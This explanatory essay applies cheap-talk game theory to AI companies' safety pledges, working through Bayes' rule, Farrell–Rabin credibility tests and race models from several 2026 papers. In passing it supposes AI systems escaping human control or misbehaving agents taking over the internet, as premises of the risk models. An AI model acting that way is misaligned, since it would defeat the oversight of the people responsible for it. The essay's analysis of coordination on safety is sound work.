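# When costless AI safety pledges can carry information between rivals

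## What is a costless pledge, and how could it change a rival's mind?

Leading AI companies race one another to build more capable systems, and some of the people who run them say publicly that the race could end in catastrophe and that they would slow down if the others did. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work has time to keep up. Competitors answered within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt one of the proposals, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right" (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026).

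Perhaps a rival should infer from the essay that Amodei is afraid and that Anthropic really would hold back if its rivals did too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives grounds for doubt, noting that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader of a race has something to gain when everyone slows down, and a company that feared nothing could have published the same essay. Economists have studied this kind of problem, which they call cheap talk, since the early 1980s.

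Cheap talk is a costless message that binds no one and gives the listener nothing to verify. It differs from a costly signal, an act that informs because an insincere sender would lose too much by taking it, and from verifiable evidence, which the listener can check without trusting the sender. The call for a slowdown was cheap talk, and so was Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the access of an employee when he made it. But evaluators with that access can report on what happens inside the company, and their reports are evidence. By late November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work with evaluators had begun. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That delay may be a costly signal, though perhaps a weak one, since Anthropic's shares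 rose about 8% on the news. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted a costlier step, an outright pause in AI research, partly to "signal seriousness to China".

A pledge usually contains several claims, and a rival has to test each one differently. One claim is about what the speaker will do. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers did the same and systems existed to verify it (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). Anthropic would make that choice after making the pledge, so a rival has to ask whether slowing down would still be attractive to Anthropic then.

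A claim about what the speaker is like works differently. When Amodei wrote that he had become convinced the risks required more prudence, he was reporting his state of mind. No later decision can make that report true, and the listener only has to ask who would have reason to make it.

Other claims are about the world. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, warned that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control. These claims apply to a rival too, and it can run its own tests. If a warning is right, the rival may also have a selfish reason to be careful, whatever Anthropic does. A rival could consistently accept that the technology is dangerous and that Amodei is frightened by it, and still not believe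 that Anthropic would slow down.

### Putting a number on trust

Game theorists describe a contest like the AI race by listing the players (here, two developers), the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, taking into account everything it cares about, such as making money and avoiding disaster. A player's type is what it privately knows about itself. In the simplest version, a developer is either sincere, meaning it would hold back if its rival did, or insincere, meaning it would race regardless. The developer knows its own type, but its rival can only estimate the probability that it is sincere.

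Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising that probability when a message arrives. Suppose the rival starts out 60% confident that the developer is sincere. Sincere developers, it thinks, make the pledge 90% of the time and insincere ones 45% of the time. Picture 100 developers of this sort. Sixty are sincere, and 54 of those make the pledge; forty are insincere, and 18 of those make it too. Of the 72 that pledge, then, 54 are sincere, which is 75%. As a formula:

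P(sincere | pledge) = (0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40) = 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75

The rival can also learn from the absence of a pledge. Only 6 of the 28 developers that make no pledge are sincere, so if the rival hears no pledge, it should lower its estimate of the chance that the developer is sincere to about 21%.

The size of the change depends only on the ratio between the two rates. Rates of 10% and 5% would have changed the rival's confidence by the same amount as 90% and 45%, because both ratios are two to one. If both kinds of developer make the pledge equally often, the rival's confidence stays at 60%, no matter how the pledge is worded.

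The main difficulty is justifying the 45% rate for insincere developers. Because the pledge is costless, an insincere developer has little reason to withhold it and some reason to make it. Amodei reports that many recruits joined Anthropic because the company was known for some responsible practice, and a developer with no fear of catastrophe wants good recruits too. If the insincere rate rose to 90%, the pledge would carry no information. A rival therefore cannot assume a pair of rates and has to work them out from what each type of developer stands to gain if the rival believes the pledge.

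### Why free talk can still be honest

Talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but people respond to it, and their responses do affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make this point in *Cheap Talk*. They consider it a verbal confusion to argue that nobody has an incentive to tell the truth when lying is free, and that a sensible rival should therefore ignore what is said. A listener with false beliefs will do something that is bad for the listener, and also bad for the speaker if their interests are close enough. In that case, even a speaker with no qualms about lying has a reason to be honest.

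Their example is a job assignment. Sally is about to join the Rayco Corporation, which has two positions to fill. One demands high ability. The other suits a person of low ability, because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco thinks it is equally likely to be high or low. In the first version, Sally is happy in the job that fits her and miserable in the other.

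| | Rayco gives her the demanding job | Rayco gives her the undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each row is a type of Sally, and each column is a choice by Rayco. The first number in a cell is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's. Both prefer the demanding job in the top row (2 beats 0 for her, 1 beats 0 for Rayco) and the undemanding one in the bottom row.

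So Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. An able Sally who claimed low ability would get 0 instead of 2, and a less able Sally who claimed high ability would get 0 instead of 1. Rayco would only lose by ignoring an honest report. An able Sally always says "my ability is high" and a less able Sally never does, so by Bayes' rule this costless claim raises Rayco's belief that she is able from 50% to 100%.

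Now change one number. The demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so Sally wants it whatever her ability.

| | Rayco gives her the demanding job | Rayco gives her the undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Rayco kept believing her, a less able Sally would claim high ability and get 2 instead of 1. Both types would then say the same thing, so Rayco would again put the chance that she is able at 50%. At 50%, it does better to give her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Rayco would have to be more than 75% sure of her ability before the demanding job became the better choice, so even a message that shifted its beliefs somewhat might not change its decision. The able Sally suffers most. She gets 0, when she would have got 2 if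 Rayco had trusted her, and she can't fix this by wording her claim differently because a less able Sally can use the same words.

A costly signal could solve her problem. Getting the demanding job raises an able Sally's payoff from 0 to 2, but a less able Sally's only from 1 to 2. If Rayco reserves the job for applicants with a certificate that costs 1.5 in money and effort, only the able Sally will get one. Any cost between 1 and 2 has this effect; below 1 both types would get the certificate, and above 2 neither would. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's six-week delay, which separates sincere developers from insincere ones only if a sincere developer gains more from a rival's trust than it loses from the delay, and an insincere one gains less than it loses.

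Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Sally's report is self-signaling in the first table but not in the second. A developer that intends to race may still want its rival to slow down. If so, its pledge that "we will slow if you do" looks like Sally's report in the second table. The two tables are extremes, however, and when the interests of speaker and listener partly coincide, talk can convey some but not all of the speaker's information.

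### The equilibrium in which nobody listens

Even in the first table, where Sally has no reason to lie, honest talk is not the only equilibrium. If Rayco ignores whatever she says and always assigns the undemanding job, Sally may as well speak at random, and if she speaks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. In the AI version, each company would dismiss the others' safety statements as marketing and, because nobody is listening, make no effort to keep its own accurate.

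The mathematics doesn't rule out babbling, because it doesn't tie words to meanings. As Farrell and Rabin point out, Sally could say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, provided Rayco understood the code. But they don't expect babbling in practice, because real people already share a language. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" In the first table the answer is reassuring, since Sally has no motive to deceive. To keep babbling going, Rayco would have to see this, understand the words "my ability is high", and still treat them as noise, which Farrell and Rabin find absurd. In their view, cheap talk can fail because the listener doesn't believe it, but not because the listener doesn't understand it. A rival who dismisses a safety pledge therefore needs to explain why an insincere developer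 would make it too, and not just object that the pledge is only words.

The shared language also lets a speaker decline to answer and be understood. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for either task or as a better-paid manager who picks the task herself. If she is manager, she and Rayco each get 3. If Rayco hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5; for the wrong one, she gets 1 and Rayco loses 2. In one equilibrium Sally reveals the right task beforehand, but only because Rayco interprets every possible remark, even "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. If Rayco instead takes plain English at its usual meaning, Sally declines to answer, and Rayco makes her manager because 3 is better than the 1.5 it would average by guessing. She stays silent whichever task is right, so Rayco learns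 nothing from her silence, unlike the rival that hears nothing from the developer in the Bayes example. A rival should therefore not expect a developer to disclose everything it credibly could.

Farrell and Rabin based the shared-language argument largely on what they called "confident introspection". They knew of only one careful experiment on whether a common language helps people reveal private information, by Sopher and Zapater in 1993, and its results gave the theory mixed support. They also observed that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. In a bargaining experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman, subjects who could talk did better than the theoretical upper limit for bargainers with private information. Farrell and Rabin took this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Volunteers in a bargaining experiment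 have less at stake than an AI company does, so a rival would be unwise to rely on such honesty.

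## When does fear of catastrophe make restraint worth matching?

A rival can believe a pledge completely and still not slow down. Rayco had to be more than 75% sure of Sally's ability before it would give her the demanding job, and a developer deciding whether to slow down has a similar threshold. That threshold depends on how much the developer fears a catastrophe and how much it wants to win.

In an example with invented numbers, two developers each choose once between racing (developing at full speed) and restraint (holding back for safety), without seeing the other's choice. If both choose restraint, each gets 6. If only one races, then with probability 0.9 it gets 10 and its rival gets 0, and with probability 0.1 it causes a catastrophe and both lose L. If both race, they split the gains and cut more corners, so each gets 4 with probability 0.88 and loses L with probability 0.12.

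L stands for everything the developer would mind about a catastrophe, from the end of its profits to the deaths of strangers. If L is 40, the catastrophe is four times as bad as winning alone is good. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the developer's average payoff for each pair of choices:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shows restraint | 6 | −0.1L |
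| Developer races | 9 − 0.1L | 3.52 − 0.12L |

The developer does best by choosing the higher of the two entries in a column. If the rival shows restraint, restraint yields 6 and racing yields 9 − 0.1L, so restraint is better when L is above 30. If the rival races, racing yields 3.52 − 0.02L more than restraint, so restraint is better only when L is above 176.

When L is below 30, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If L is 20, both race and get 1.12 each, while mutual restraint would give them 6 each. A developer with so little fear of catastrophe is a dominant racer, meaning that it races whatever it expects its rival to do.

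Between 30 and 176, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each developer prefers to show restraint if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

If L is above 176, restraint is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does. For example, if L is 200 and the rival races, the developer loses 20 by holding back and 20.48 by racing.

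The stag hunt covers a wide range because restraint does little good on its own. A developer's restraint removes a 10% risk of catastrophe if the rival also holds back, but only cuts the risk from 12% to 10% if the rival races. A developer must fear catastrophe a great deal for the smaller reduction to be worth the lost gains.

### How sure does a developer have to be?

Suppose the developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Restraint pays at least as much as racing when

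p × 6 + (1 − p) × (−0.1L) ≥ p × (9 − 0.1L) + (1 − p) × (3.52 − 0.12L)

Collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ (3.52 − 0.02L) / (0.52 + 0.08L)

The right-hand side is the required confidence, the minimum probability of the rival's restraint that makes one's own restraint worthwhile. It falls quickly as fear of catastrophe grows.

| L | Both show restraint | Developer races alone | Rival races alone | Both race | Required confidence |
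|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 7 | −2 | 1.12 | out of reach |
| 40 | 6 | 5 | −4 | −1.28 | 73% |
| 100 | 6 | −1 | −10 | −8.48 | 18% |
| 200 | 6 | −11 | −20 | −20.48 | none needed |

Cheap talk does not change the payoffs in this table. It can only change p, so it can affect the decision only in the middle range, and often it doesn't even there. Suppose a pledge raises a developer's confidence in its rival's restraint from 60% to 75%, as in the Bayes example. With an L of 40, the developer switches from racing to restraint. With an L of 100, it would have held back anyway, and with an L of 35, it needs 85% confidence, so it keeps racing. This pledge changes the behaviour only of developers whose L is between about 39 and 47.

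The pledge may not change p at all. A developer with an L of 40 that has decided to race gets 5 if its rival holds back and −1.28 if the rival doesn't. It therefore also has a reason to promise restraint, and the rival cannot see its L.

### When rivals can watch and respond

Real developers see some of what their rivals do and can change course after their first choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes up Amodei's call to pace the frontier and asks when two profit-seeking firms would do so without any government making them.

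In the model, each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past efforts. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capability is above this threshold. Both firms then face a disaster hazard, a probability of disaster per unit of time that can grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

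If the two firms start level at the safety threshold and both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace themselves, moving up only as fast as the threshold does, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and is worthwhile for both if the hazard is smaller than that.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its own capability falls behind while its rival's keeps rising, so it sacrifices growth of (1 − g)α, and the hazard has to exceed this larger figure before slowing down against a rival that always races is worthwhile. Because the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it really is. They find three regions:

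- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, with one firm slightly ahead and a rival that never slows. The leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. The difference is small, but a leader that doesn't expect its rival to slow down in response will still race at once.

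The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is widest when a rival's progress hurts most. It corresponds to the stag hunt. The racing region differs from the one-shot example, where developers with little fear face a prisoner's dilemma and race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is too low to support pacing, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together. A firm has little temptation to break away from pacing because it can expect its rival to race in reply. Racing may still leave the public worse off, since the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits.

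All this depends on each firm seeing what the other does. AI companies build models internally well before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag before a firm's capability becomes visible and starts to earn money. A firm can then speed up in secret for the length of the lag and gain a permanent lead before its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, their formulas for the case above give pacing a value of 0.40 per unit of initial profit. Breaking away is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once and 0.42 if it never notices. The two choices are equally valuable at a lag of about 0.6 time units, long enough for a firm at full speed to more than triple its profits if its rival stood still, and pacing collapses at any longer lag. Pacing survives any lag if the hazard is high enough and fails whatever the lag if the hazard is low enough,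 so hiding capabilities changes the outcome only at hazards in between.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in a company could shorten the lag. If so, besides providing evidence about Anthropic, the access that Amodei promised reduces the gain from cheating, and a rival can work that out without judging whether Amodei is sincere.

Pacing in this model also requires more of the leader than "we will slow if you do" suggests. The leading firm waits at the threshold while the other develops at full speed until it catches up, and then both keep to the pace of safety. The laggard can therefore race for a while without breaking the arrangement. If the leader is already far above the threshold and safety is far behind, it races forever, because it would give up too much growth by waiting and the danger would persist during the wait. Faster safety research helps because firms then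 give up less growth by keeping to the threshold, but the racing equilibrium remains even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models trust between firms. Each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops, and stopping is irreversible. Suppose each firm would stop if it knew the other would. Low trust then leads to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help. A firm that can quickly find out that its rival has stopped may prefer to keep going until it does, and if both firms do this, neither stops early. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

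### Leaders and laggards fear different things

Governments worry about who is ahead as well as about catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or join a moratorium. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure that comes from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and moves more slowly, but it may still win, and would do so without losing control of its AI.

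The cost of losing control, C, is relative to the value of a safe win, so a C of 2 makes the catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good. Each state has two thresholds for C. Above its cooperation threshold, it pauses if the other state pauses. Above its unilateral-break threshold, it pauses even if the other races. (The developers in the example above have the same two thresholds, at 3 and 17.6 times the value of winning alone.) Write q for the chance that the other state would win if both made the same choice, and W for the winner's advantage, which is 1 when the winner takes everything. The formulas are

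cooperation: C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

unilateral break: C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

where B is the boost that a state gets from racing against a pausing rival. It equals 0.15 divided by a measure of technological uncertainty: the surer everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, the more a sprint helps.

A laggard has a high q, because the other state will probably win, and so both its thresholds are higher than the frontrunner's. With a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty (0.1), the formulas give these values of C:

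| Capability gap | Frontrunner pauses if the laggard does | Frontrunner pauses anyway | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does | Laggard pauses anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any C | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "strategic worlds". When the states are level, the world depends on C. Below 1.6 is Preemption, where both race. From 1.6 to 8.9 is Trust, which is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when there is a gap between the states. If the gap is 0.2 and C is 2, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to gamble, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

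With these settings, Trust disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13. So the game can be a stag hunt, and talk can be useful, only when the rivals are close to each other. When one is well ahead, reassuring the leader is pointless because it will pause whenever the laggard would, and reassuring the laggard doesn't remove its reason to gamble. Whether there is a race then depends on the laggard's fear. An observer who hears a frightened statement from the leading company, such as Amodei's, learns about the rival whose fear matters less.

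All the thresholds fall when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is more uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed. Doubling that uncertainty moves the Trust band for level rivals from 1.6–8.9 down to about 0.8–2.2, with Safe Harmony above it. These figures somewhat overstate the case for restraint, because a pausing state in the model can still win the prize, while a developer that holds back against a racer in the example at the start of this section gets nothing.

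Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is talk, and although the institutes cost money, none of it shows what a state would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

Two of the four worlds, Preemption and Safe Harmony, already appear in the model that started this literature, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in which teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model did not allow a catastrophe to be worse than victory was good, which ruled out Trust. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result, in which visibility makes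 pacing easier, because the 2016 teams choose their safety level only once. Learning that a rival is close can only make them hurry, since they have no later chance to reward restraint or respond to a breach.

### Is the AI race really a stag hunt?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. He said, "I think so," and Amodei said that he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh observe that this suggests each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. Firms in a stag hunt have these preferences, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also claim to have them, so the argument has to rest on the payoffs rather than on such statements.

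People who think racing is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give this view's payoffs as 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint while the rival races. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same game by assuming that a state wants to maximise its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a more distant one. That payoff leaves out catastrophe, so L is zero in the terms used here and racing is the better choice by assumption.

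When a model of the race includes the loss from a catastrophe, matching a rival's restraint can become the better choice if that loss is large enough. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the first country to build human-level AI a payoff A and the other country a smaller payoff B. If either accelerates at the expense of safety, both bear an expected cost c. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and a stag hunt, with two equilibria, if it is less. If x is 0.3 and A − B is 100, the game changes from one to the other when c is 20. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also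 for RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models the race as a game that becomes a stag hunt when the chance of doom exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post was replying to a commentator who thought deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%", which would be right if doom were only as bad as winning is good.

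The post gives mutual restraint a value of zero. If the 6 in this section's example is also set to zero, the result matches the post's. With a 10% risk, the switch happens at an L of 90, nine times the prize. With the 6 restored, it happens at 30, so developers that can keep selling their existing AI need much less fear to prefer a mutual pause. But a reader of the post pointed out that an individual leader may expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age, which would make the prize far larger and raise the L at which the switch happens.

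*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for a stag hunt. It accepts the racing advocates' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and argues that these premises make a race self-defeating. A rival that expects to be at another state's mercy has reason to attack that state's data centres before the project is finished. AI able to overwhelm every army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability needed for such an advantage makes escape more likely. Even under control, it would give the few people in charge of it the means to overthrow their own democracy. If both states accept this argument, both prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and each will build it only if it thinks the other will.

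Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual cooperation pays each side 10, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other side gets 0. A state with these payoffs needs to be only 11% confident of the other's restraint to cooperate. But elsewhere in the same paper they imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, with either outcome equally bad. The United States then builds even though it is 80% confident of China's restraint, because it would need 90% confidence to hold back. The stag hunt label fits both cases, so it reveals little about how much confidence a state needs. A pledge that would be ample in the first case would be useless in the second.

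### When the shared loss cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't restrain anyone once a race is under way. Two players compete to deploy human-level AI first. The leader pays a deployment cost and wins a prize if the AI is safe, while the follower gets little or nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. The expected loss is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two.

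Suppose the prize is 15, deployment costs 9, the AI is safe with probability 0.9 and the loss is 90. The leader's average payoff is 13.5 − 9 − 9 = −4.5, and the follower's is −9, which is the expected loss. Leading is therefore better by 4.5. If the loss doubles to 180, the payoffs fall to −13.5 and −18, and leading is still better by 4.5. With these numbers, a player prefers to lead whenever the prize is above 10, whatever the size of the loss, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 20 (or 30 with the doubled loss). Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence is different because a state that refrains from a first strike survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

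Tan's arithmetic is correct and consistent with the stag hunt, but it leaves out the outcome in which neither player deploys and both get 0. With that outcome included, a player with a prize of 15 and a loss of 90 would rather hold back if its rival does (0 against −4.5), and would rather lead than follow if its rival is going to deploy (−4.5 against −9). The suicide region is a stag hunt in which each player already expects the other to deploy. In the RAND model, the cost c cancels when the rival accelerates, as Tan describes, because both of a country's options include it, but c counts in full when the rival is careful, because then only accelerating brings the cost.

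The two camps therefore differ in what they assume the rival will do if one waits. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice before the race begins, whereas in Tan's game the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". On that assumption pledges are useless, because p is zero before anyone speaks and stays there. But the assumption is a belief about the rival, not a fact about the payoffs, and Tan relaxes it later in the same paper. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the catastrophe again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that one's own conduct influences the opponent's. They seem right about certainty.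 In the example with an L of 100, even an 18% chance of the rival's restraint is enough to make restraint worth matching, and ruling out that chance would take great confidence in the rival's recklessness.

Tan's second argument is harder to answer. If each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, each will expect waiting to raise the risk of catastrophe, because waiting leaves the decision to someone more likely to cause one. The more a developer fears a catastrophe, the more it then wants to beat its rival. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and attributes the reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Altman.

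The effect on required confidence is large. If the developer in this section's example instead expects a 20% risk when its rival races alone and 16% when both race, while its own lone race still carries 10%, required confidence at an L of 100 rises from 18% to 51%. It also no longer falls to zero as L grows, because the developer always needs to be at least 29% confident of its rival's restraint before it will hold back. Even if such a developer is as frightened as it says, a rival that believes it has still learned nothing about whether it will slow down.

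## Which pledges pass the Farrell–Rabin tests of credibility?

Sally's ability was already a fact when she described it to Rayco, but a pledge to slow down is about something the developer has yet to do. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Susan, who tells Roberto what she is about to do. Her statement is self-signaling if she wants Roberto to believe it when it is true but not when it is false, like Sally's report when she had no reason to lie. But Susan can still change her mind, so Roberto should also ask whether she would want to go through with it once she thought he believed her. If she would, her statement is self-committing.

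In Farrell and Rabin's easiest case, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Dinner together is worth 3 to each of them at a good restaurant and 1 at the station. If they go to different places, each gets nothing, except that anyone who eats alone at the station loses 2. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too, so the statement is self-committing. It is also self-signaling, because if she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to Eatery 2. Farrell and Rabin expect Roberto to believe her.

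Rivals' interests are less well aligned. In Farrell and Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort in a joint enterprise. In their stag hunt, taken from the game theorist Robert Aumann, Artemis and Calliope each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. The table gives the speaker's payoffs in both games and the payoffs for an AI developer with an L of 40, which means it thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning alone would be good. "Cooperating" means high effort, hunting stag or restraint.

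| | Both cooperate | Only the listener cooperates | Only the speaker cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 9 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| AI developer, L = 40 | 6 | 5 | −4 | −1.28 |

Suppose Susan promises high effort in the prisoner's dilemma. If Roberto believed her and worked hard, she would get 8 by slacking and only 7 by keeping her word, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signaling either, because she wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do. Roberto, who has the same payoffs, would slack even if he believed her. Farrell and Rabin mention that people who play this game for moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate with a cooperator, which makes it a stag hunt in practice.

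Artemis's promise to hunt stag comes closer to passing the tests. It is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and goes after the stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signaling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to go after the stag. Artemis then has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7.

Baliga and Morris (2002) turned the two tests into formulas in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*. Here, g(a, b) is the speaker's payoff when the speaker does a and the listener does b, and R(a) is the listener's best reply to a.

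An action a is self-committing if g(a, R(a)) > g(a′, R(a)) for every other action a′ of the speaker.

A game is self-signaling if g(a, R(a)) > g(a, b) for every action a of the speaker and every action b of the listener other than R(a).

The self-committing formula compares the speaker's actions for a fixed reply by the listener, whereas the self-signaling formula compares the listener's replies for a fixed action by the speaker. Self-signaling is demanding because the condition must hold for every action the speaker might take, including the one the speaker has promised not to take. A pledge not to race would be self-signaling only if a developer that was going to race wanted its rival to know.

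### Would Artemis say it anyway?

Aumann thought that a promise like Artemis's was worthless. He made the argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) sets out its steps. Suppose that saying "I will hunt stag" makes Calliope more likely to hunt stag. Then Artemis gains by saying it whether she plans to hunt stag or rabbits, so she will say it in either case. Calliope therefore learns only that Artemis would like her to hunt stag, which she could already see from the payoffs.

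Artemis may plan to hunt rabbits even though both hunters do best with the stag, because hunting stag alone gets her nothing. Hunting stag is her better choice only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will join her. If she seriously doubts that Calliope will listen, she can promise stag, hunt rabbits and hope that Calliope believed her. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 1998, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*).

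Joseph Farrell replied to this argument in 1988, before Aumann published it. He thought it mattered whether Artemis chooses her prey before or after she speaks. If she chooses first, Aumann's argument is compelling, because her words can't affect a decision she has already made. If she speaks first, she chooses knowing what Calliope has heard, and the stag is her best choice if she thinks Calliope believed her. Farrell found matters "rather unclear" in that case.

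The same distinction applies to AI developers. A company that promises restraint on a model it is already training has probably decided what to do, so a rival should accept Aumann's argument and doubt the promise. If training hasn't started, the decision is still open, and the rival's reaction may influence it.

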